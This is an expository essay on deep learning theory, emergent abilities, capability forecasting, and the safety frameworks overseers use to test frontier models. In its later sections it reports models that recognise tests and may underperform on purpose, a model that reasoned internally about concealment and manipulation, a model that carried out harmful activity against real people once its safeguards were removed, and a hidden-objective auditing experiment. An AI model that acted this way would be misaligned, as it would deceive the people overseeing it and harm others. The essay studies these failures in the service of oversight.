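Nguyen explains why developers can do without explanations, but the faulty scaling rule of 2020 suggests that this sometimes leads to mistakes. Scaling also did not stop researchers from looking for explanations. Most of the tested mechanisms in the table for advances since 2012 date from 2018 or later, when scaling was already the main source of progress.

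### The case that a theory is forming

Simon and colleagues think the search is beginning to succeed. They expect a theory like mechanics in physics, describing training through averages and totals instead of following every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and patterns that recur across very different networks. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

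One of their examples went from observation to explanation in about a year. Suppose a weight sits in a bowl-shaped valley of the loss, and call the curvature of the valley its sharpness. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by

1 − learning rate × sharpness

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. Training should therefore break down when sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 here.

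In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises during training until it reaches almost exactly this limit, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling over time. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training doesn't diverge. The growing swings push the weights toward flatter parts of the loss, which lowers the sharpness again. The resulting equations closely match the paths that real networks take. The rise in sharpness itself remains unexplained for realistic networks.

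Theorists have also made some progress in explaining why the best settings stop changing at fairly small widths under maximal update parametrization. Simon and colleagues cite work since 2024 suggesting that a few measurable properties of the network stabilize quickly as it widens and roughly determine the best settings.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including that able people have sought a theory for decades and would have found one by now. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can measure everything inside them, and that many more people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience now work on the problem. This is a fair reply to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

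Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems, which have little to do with large language models. Simon and colleagues concede that understanding language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful, for example when developers carry settings from small models to large ones. The table supports this, since weight initialization and maximal update parametrization both passed the prediction test without anyone understanding a whole network.

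Some critics say that a model's behavior is what matters, and that a theory of weights and slopes is too detailed to describe it. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs study at several levels, just as an animal can be studied through physics, biology and psychology, and that their theory corresponds to the physics. Others say that the real need is a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues reply that both are necessary. This reply concedes a good deal, because most theories of generalization and scaling still leave out the structure of real data, which Simon and colleagues list among their open problems.

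The last objection is that AI will work out how AI works before people do. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, but that forecast could easily be wrong. Their other answer, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, unless they are willing to trust the systems to police themselves.

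Simon and colleagues have made their optimism testable by listing ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the network design, before anyone trains a model. They also have a working assumption that real networks are rough approximations of infinitely large ones, which they say would be false if being finite gave networks some general advantage that they could not get in any other way.

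## Were sudden gains in what models can do seen coming?

Forecasters usually expected language models to improve, but their predictions of when a particular ability would arrive were often off by years. Several of the largest gains came from new ways of prompting or training models, which no trend line had included. A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend led people to expect, so whether one has happened depends partly on how people measure ability. Researchers have argued about that since 2022.

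### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They surveyed published results and found dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion clearly did better.

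The size required for a task varied between models. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion weights for arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion. Wei and colleagues thought better training data could lower such thresholds.

Results from smaller models misled even experts. Brown and colleagues attributed GPT-3's poor performance at comparing word meanings to its design or training objective, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the task with the same general design and 540 billion weights, so greater scale was enough.

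### Ten steps in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all of which have to be right, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself ten times:

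| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

If only perfect answers count, scores start near zero, rise a little, and then jump from 11% to 60%, whereas counting wrong steps shows steady progress. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model that is right once in 1,000 tries will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

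Multiple-choice tests can produce a similar effect with a single step. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest models beat chance. Of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks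 appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly. Most of the account's predictions should have failed if the jumps had been real changes in the models' outputs.

### What a change of score leaves over

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores were near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

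Some abilities also have a threshold that no choice of score removes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports another reply, by Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss instead of size. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, which remained when they used continuous scores.

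Researchers have also seen abrupt changes while a single network trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a model's output changed suddenly at the same time, and the loss itself has a bump when induction heads form. The original dispute, however, was about finished models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which ones reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

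Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, claimed in a heading about the 2023 work that artificial general intelligence "Will Be Foreseeable". That goes well beyond the evidence, because the arithmetic only turns a success rate per step into a score. A forecaster still needs to know the future success rate and the number of steps in the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden under one score and gradual under a finer one should still count as emergent. For someone who needs a working program, a rise from 11% to 60% is a large change even if the loss fell smoothly.

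### "Let's think step by step"

Other gains came from unaltered models. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to try to bring out what a model can already do. Its best-known success is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described it in January 2022. When they put eight worked solutions in the prompt, PaLM's accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

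That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the worked solutions were unnecessary. They took a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling and added a few words to each question in a set of arithmetic word problems:

| Words added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think." | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

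Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Customers had already been using the model without knowing that one sentence could nearly quadruple its score on these problems.

The idea had precedents. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate results of long additions, and Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell tried a prompt that told GPT-3 to split a problem into steps. People had reason to expect some benefit from written steps, but there is no sign that anyone expected gains of this size from a prompt alone.

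Jason Wei's group ran ablations to find out what caused the improvement. Replacing the reasoning steps with a row of dots gave about the same accuracy as ordinary prompting, and so did putting the steps after the answer. The improvement therefore depended on the model writing out the actual steps before it answered.

The usual explanation for why writing out steps helps is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces a token. It runs through all its layers again for each new token, so a model with 80 layers that writes 100 tokens can apply up to 8,000 layers in sequence. In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues supported this explanation with a proof. They showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, transformers of fixed depth cannot directly answer certain arithmetic problems unless they become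 impractically large, but a transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps.

The explanation does not account for why the technique seemed to need large models, a requirement that depended on how developers trained models at the time. In the 2022 results, the technique beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion weights. Three years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on reasoning written by a much larger one, and the smaller model solved 84% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

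### Reasoning models

Developers next trained models to produce useful chains of thought without special prompts. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right output. In the simplest version, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the successful solutions.

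OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. However, earlier trends had not shown when this method would start to work.

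DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. One version, R1-Zero, started from a model trained only to predict text and received rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format. During training, its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

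In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. For example, if training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 50 to 30 in 50, the trained model seems to have a new ability when each model gets one try. But the original has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model favor solutions it could already produce.

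Rulin Shao and colleagues found a more extreme case that June. When they rewarded one model's answers at random, its accuracy on the MATH sample still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so much of that model's gain must have come from something it already had. The effect was weak or absent in other families of models, so this result is poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

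By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' result was partly due to short training.

The distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one also weakens as tasks get longer, and it nearly disappears when the ability is very unreliable. If a task has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The first model can in principle do everything the second can, but few people would run it 23,000 times or be able to pick out the one good result.

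If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, someone could have estimated o1's performance beforehand by sampling the older model many times. Yue and colleagues' method makes this possible for short problems with checkable answers, but it came after the models it would have helped to predict.

### Forecasts that people wrote down

In August 2021, Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict progress on several benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on recognizing images deliberately altered to fool models.

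The forecast underestimated how soon new methods would arrive, as Minerva's result shows. Minerva was a version of PaLM, and the original PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on scientific text, together with chain-of-thought prompting, raised this to 33.6%, and taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 50.3%. The paper that introduced MATH had said that scaling alone would be an impractical way to solve it and that new methods would probably be necessary. That was a sensible reading of the trend, and the new methods arrived within about a year.

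Later forecasts also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

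Experts' long-range forecasts have been unstable. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. After another year of progress, a survey of 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047, which was 13 years earlier.

### The time-horizon trend

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on a scale that isn't capped at 100%. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

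In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are now below four minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is 320 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on which models the trend includes. Extending each by a year from Opus 4.5 gives very different results:

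| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast, made that January, of how long the tasks that AI models could complete would be by the end of the year, measured in human working time. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

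On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is at the upper edge of Cotra's range and close to the middle row of the table. The simple trend was therefore a better guide than most expert judgment, though it was accurate only to within a factor of about two, and the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

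The measurements are not precise enough to say much more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about as large as the gap between neighboring rows of the table. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4 was easier to achieve than the chart suggests.

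The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's update included some that depend on judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation or grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people on these. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' tasks are messier, so both sets of figures may be accurate for the tasks they measure. Forecasting the time horizon is therefore not the same as forecasting how much work AI can take over.

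### The Riemann hypothesis

A trend in average ability does not show when a particular achievement will come. The clearest recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

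Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, collected earlier predictions of when the hypothesis would be resolved. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a resolution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Many users rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. When someone asked Claude for the probability of a resolution within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

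There had been signs that a proof might be possible. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving an open problem. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians had also been unable to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quoted a mathematician who called its implications "staggering". Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement that day and ends on November 16, 41 days later. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) still called the proof a "huge surprise".

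The forecasts moved in the right direction during those months, but much too slowly, and afterward some may have moved too far. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that the probability a prediction market gave to its being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought the first figure was too low and the second was an overreaction. Forecasters had no theory of which problems are hard for AI, so one surprising result changed their estimates for a very different problem.

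### Where the Mythos models' hacking skills came from

Anthropic's developers were surprised by their own model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the company announced it in April 2026, its security researchers reported that it was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. They wrote that they had not explicitly trained it for this, and that the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one test, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

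Part of the reason may be that an attack on a browser needs many steps to go right. If it took 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 77% to 95% would raise the success rate of the whole attack from about 0.5% to 36%. A steady gain in ordinary programming could then appear as a sudden gain in hacking. Someone tracking the success rate of each step might have seen this coming, but they would have needed to know beforehand which steps to measure.

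Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do, so its statement is good evidence that the skills were a side effect, but weaker evidence about which improvement caused them. Separating the effects of coding, reasoning and autonomy would take an ablation, such as training a comparable model with much less coding practice, which would be very expensive at this scale.

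## What can overseers do when nobody can explain a new capability?

Overseers are the people who judge whether an AI system is safe to build or release, such as a developer's safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators. Because they cannot wait years for an explanation, they test each model for particular dangerous abilities, decide beforehand which abilities call for stronger safeguards, and leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve before the next test. This works fairly well for dangers that people have foreseen and that grow gradually, but it protects much less against abilities that arrive suddenly or that nobody thought to test.

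### How a safety margin works

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the original safety margin. Anthropic measured the margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It planned to run tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set warning levels low enough that a model reaching them would still need six times more effective compute to become dangerous.

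Suppose a score of 80 on some test means danger, and scores rise by 10 points whenever effective compute doubles. A safety margin that covers a sixfold increase in effective compute spans about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the warning level is 54. A model that scores 53 triggers no warning. If effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test, its successor scores 73, which is still safe. But if each doubling starts to add 20 points, the successor scores 93. The margin protects people only while scores keep rising at about the old rate.

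Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its public log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

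### The rules in 2026

Anthropic's current policy names four kinds of dangerous ability. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known weapons (CB-1), and replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2). The others are carrying out serious sabotage in places that rely heavily on AI, and automating research, especially AI research. Anthropic no longer specifies which test results would cross these thresholds because it says it cannot yet be that specific in advance. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

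The threshold for AI research is the most precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic must also judge whether the doubling plausibly came from automation rather than from more staff or chips. The obvious test would be to have the company work without AI for a while. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

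OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. An ability that makes existing routes to severe harm easier counts as High, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. An ability that opens up new routes counts as Critical and requires safeguards during development too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it can be measured. This is a sensible condition for a rule, but probably nobody has built a test for an ability that surprises everyone. A critic also objected, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards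 should provide.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached its third version in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. Its margin is an alert threshold on early-warning tests, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. Choosing that threshold requires estimating how fast models will improve between rounds.

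The European Union has turned such estimates into something close to a legal duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

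The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after testing, elicitation failures, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer that expected to reach a risk tier in 18 months and got there in nine should therefore trust its next estimate less. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law. But developers only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where this helps reduce risk, so outsiders often cannot check the forecasts against what happened.

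The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments but sets no rules. It concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, stay steady or become much faster.

In terms of the four tests, these documents rely mostly on expectation:

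| Document | Which of the four tests it relies on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Expectation for most thresholds, attribution for AI research, and some evidence about mechanism when checking whether models have dangerous goals |
| OpenAI's framework | Expectation, because someone must foresee a danger and build a measure of it |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Expectation, because the alert threshold depends on the rate of improvement |
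| EU code | Expectation, in the form of written forecasts with reasons |
| International AI Safety Report | Expectation, but as several scenarios instead of one forecast |

None of them relies on prediction in the strict sense, because no theory exists from which anyone could derive a large model's abilities.

### Why tests and trends might be enough

Testing made dangerous machines safer long before engineers could explain how the machines failed. Boilers on American steamboats often burst in the early nineteenth century, and in 1852 Congress required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Nobody had a theory of how cracks spread through a material until Alan Griffith published one in 1920, but a boiler that had just held 150 pounds per square inch would probably hold 100.

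Overseers can test whether a model can help someone make a weapon even if nobody knows how the model does it. Abilities that seem to appear suddenly often improve smoothly when scored on a finer scale, so frequent tests should give some warning. Simple trends have also generally been better forecasts than most expert judgment.

Even with a complete theory of how neural networks learn, overseers would need other facts to assess a new capability. Whether a weapon design works depends on chemistry and biology, and whether a group could carry it out depends on the group's skills and equipment.

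### Why they might not be enough

The boiler test worked because inspectors knew that pressure was the danger and could apply more of it than the boiler would have to hold in use. But engineers who don't understand a failure can design a misleading test. De Havilland repeatedly pressurized a section of cabin from the Comet, the first jet airliner, and it lasted about 18,000 cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights. An earlier trial at about twice the normal pressure had strengthened the metal at the test section's weakest points, leaving that section stronger than the cabins that carried passengers.

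A weak test of an AI model also gives false comfort, usually because testers get less out of the model than users later will. Anthropic acknowledges in its log that some of its early tests omitted chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer). Both techniques were well known, and Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But testers can't use a technique that nobody has invented yet, which was once true of chain-of-thought prompting. Overseers can reduce this problem by retesting released models whenever a better technique appears, though by then people may already have copies of an open model.

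Tests also cover only some of the known dangers, and they can stop being informative. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic has admitted its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two further limitations: abilities "might change suddenly with scale", and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose.

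Open-ended trials can catch some of what a list misses. According to 吕, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards removed, and the model carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations. The test revealed this behavior only after the model had acted outside the test.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

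Anthropic's recent decisions about biology are examples of such judgments. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

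Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided it had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Teams used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating a minor variation on existing work as new.

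Mowshowitz agreed that an incremental improvement was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but he expected that someone would eventually find a way around the models' failures. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He added that Anthropic should state what result would have crossed the threshold.

Three out of ten is well short of a workable plan, so the verdict on this model is probably correct. But designing a weapon requires good judgment at many points, so a model's overall success could stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, as it can on other tasks with many steps. Scoring each judgment separately might give earlier warning than scoring the whole report. And if Anthropic named the decisive result before testing, nobody could move the threshold after seeing the score.

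The evidence also depends on few people. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, with only three judging help with chemical weapons. They suspected that an automated test on designing RNA sequences understated the model's ability, because they estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. People had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its conclusions about biology before release, as it had for some other risks.

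An overseer who doubts a model's test results can make its safeguards stricter than those results seem to require. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company first released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. This did not require anyone to forecast what the model could do, but it also shut out legitimate researchers. The approach also depends on the safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The article adds that the setting responsible had also turned off logging, which helped the fault go unnoticed, and that a later review found no evidence of misuse.

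### What an explanation would add

Overseers can use an explanation to decide what to measure, as engineers eventually did with the theory of cracks in metal. They can also use one to rule out an ability without testing for it. For example, the way induction heads work implies that an ordinary one-layer transformer will not form them. Nobody can yet make a similar argument that a model cannot design a new pathogen. If an ability appears suddenly, knowing its cause would help overseers judge which other abilities are likely to improve with it.

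An explanation also shows where a trend should stop. Nguyen points out that regularities in deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon. Simon and colleagues hope for a general theory that includes its own limits, so that people know when they can rely on it. They also argue that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". That may be too pessimistic, since governments regulated boilers and drugs with little theory. But those regulators could describe the harm they were trying to prevent, which is harder when a new model's abilities are unknown.

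Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is the most likely near-term source of explanations for new capabilities. So far it has been more useful for detecting deception than for forecasting abilities. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that early versions of the model had reasoned internally about concealment and manipulation without writing any of it in their chain of thought, so someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed it.

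Interpretability can also help with elicitation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its ordinary test results had made its behavior look somewhat better than it was.

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result suggests that access matters a great deal. But it comes from one experiment with an objective the researchers had planted, and it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the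 successful teams used several methods.

Interpretability methods remain patchy. When Anthropic's researchers traced the steps behind a model's individual answers in 2025, they found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into meaningful features, did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. There is no well-known case of interpretability revealing a dangerous new ability in a large model before ordinary tests did.

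### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a model they don't have. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was stronger than its best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it heavily for coding and other work and had no plan to release it. On an internal test of 449 of Anthropic's own research problems, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

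In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept Model 2 private because it was too specialized, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions never meant for release. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right, and each would imply something different about the risk.

Overseers also learn about internal models late. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of July 15, a month before publication. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, and promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. At the pace reported in November, the length of tasks that models can complete roughly triples in six months, the longest gap between reports. California now requires large developers to send the state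 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these still depend on the developers' own tests.

Outside review has improved as reviewers have gained access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey was small and its questions were unclear. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing.

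Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed when it released Mythos 5.2.

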